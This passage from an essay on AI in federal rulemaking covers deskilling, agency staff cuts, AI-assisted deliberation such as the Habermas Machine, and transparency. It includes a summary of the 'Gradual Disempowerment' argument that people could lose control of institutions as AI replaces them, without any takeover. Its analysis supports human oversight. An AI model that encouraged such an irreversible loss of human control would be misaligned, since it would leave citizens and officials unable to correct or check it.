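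After the demonstration at the Department of Transportation, one employee said the presenter seemed to think the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreading safety rules properly takes the knowledge that comes from writing them. Skerry expects that checking everything in an AI draft and finding what it left out would often take longer than having experts write the rule.

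A study of doctors provides some evidence that people lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, these doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The fall took only months, but the patients before and after were different people, so the AI may not explain all of it.

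The usual reply, that every tool makes some skill obsolete, works better for calculators than for AI. Few people regret that clerks no longer do long division, and a calculator's answers don't need checking by someone who can divide. Nobody claims that AI drafts of aviation rules can go without checking by specialists. A better reply is that AI could take over the dull work and leave specialists more time for judgment, but that depends on keeping the specialists. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, by the time ProPublica reported on its plans. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the administration as working at cross-purposes by cutting the workforce while trying to rescind numerous regulations.

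In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Most assurances about AI in government assume that a person will check its work, but this official was saying that there aren't enough people to do that.

### Whether delegation can be undone

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need shrinks as AI replaces people in one role after another, and institutions that hold back from replacing them may lose to competitors that don't. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a government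 that gets most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies has less reason to listen to voters and more to listen to the companies.

A ministry could become dependent on AI without any dramatic event. For example, a new minister wants officials to write the rules again, but the people who knew how have retired, and AI has since produced thousands of detailed provisions that refer to one another. She is legally free to go back, but doing so would take ten years and she will be in office for three.

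Pensioners are a good counterexample to the larger argument. Most of them no longer work, and armies don't recruit them, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their support because they vote. The right to vote can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count because the result is enforced by judges, election officials and police officers, who are also people. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect everyone if software did those jobs too.

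The full scenario is a forecast about a distant stage of automation, and the evidence can't yet confirm or refute it. Its early stage is easier to test. A ministry could switch off its AI system for a month each year and see whether its staff can still write a rule.

### AI that helps people deliberate

Some researchers would rather use AI to help citizens reach a view together than to recommend one to officials. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in rounds:

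1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many statements that the group as a whole might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these statements, and the program picks the winner of a simulated vote.
4. The members criticise the winning statement.
5. The language model revises it in light of their criticisms, and the members vote on the results.

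More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by a human mediator 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the process than before. The revised statements gave particular weight to the minority's criticisms, so they did not simply restate the majority's view.

A preference of 56% is a modest win, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members also never spoke to one another. Hearing a carer describe how she pays her mother's bills might change a member's mind about shared accounts, and perhaps about carers too. Members who only read a well-written compromise miss that exchange. A statement that every member accepts can also be wrong, or unfair to people outside the group. Five citizens might agree to exempt carers who have a doctor's letter, without knowing that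 some parents with dementia refuse to see a doctor.

In early 2025, local leaders in Warren County, Kentucky, ran a larger and less tightly structured exercise, asking residents online what the area should be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 proposals. AI from Google's Jigsaw unit then grouped and summarised the proposals. No county could hold a meeting of that size. But the participants were self-selected, and officials were free to ignore their views.

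People may also stay away from a deliberation because AI runs it. In a survey of 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, and expected it to be worse. People who thought well of AI were less put off. An AI-run assembly could therefore attract an unrepresentative group even if its software treated all participants equally.

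This is still a better way to involve the public than a program that estimates what people want without asking them. Participants can see the statement, object to it and vote against it, so they have a check on the AI that nobody has on a summary of 9,000 comments. But the organisers keep a good deal of power because they choose the question. "How should we treat shared accounts?" and "How should we stop people hiding money in shared accounts?" would lead to different compromises.

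### Conditions that both sides accept

Defenders and critics both demand that people with the proper authority choose the aims of policy, and that officials who understand the subject check the AI's work. Sætra's technocracy leaves fundamental goals to people, and so does the white paper from the Emirates, at least in principle. Skerry would prefer to keep AI out of rulemaking, but since agencies already use it, she asks for thorough human verification.

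Neither is possible if nobody knows where an agency used AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Ascher, a lawyer who argues for disclosure, wants people to use the comment process to ask agencies how they used AI in a rule, and whether outsiders built, modified or ran the AI. Defenders of AI have little reason to object, because an agency that is proud of its tool should be willing to say where it used AI.

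Defenders should also welcome testing AI on the actual task, since they argue that it produces better results. The control and backup that Sætra demands would address part of the worry about irreversibility, if the backup includes people who can still do the work.

Consult comes closest to meeting these conditions, because its task is narrow, the government published an evaluation, and officials still write the policy. The deregulation tool reversed the burden of proof, because staff had to justify their own judgments against its output. The Department of Transportation's plan could meet the conditions in principle, but probably not in 30 days. If specialists have to check every claim in a draft and look for omissions, having Gemini write it in 20 minutes hardly shortens the time needed to make a rule.
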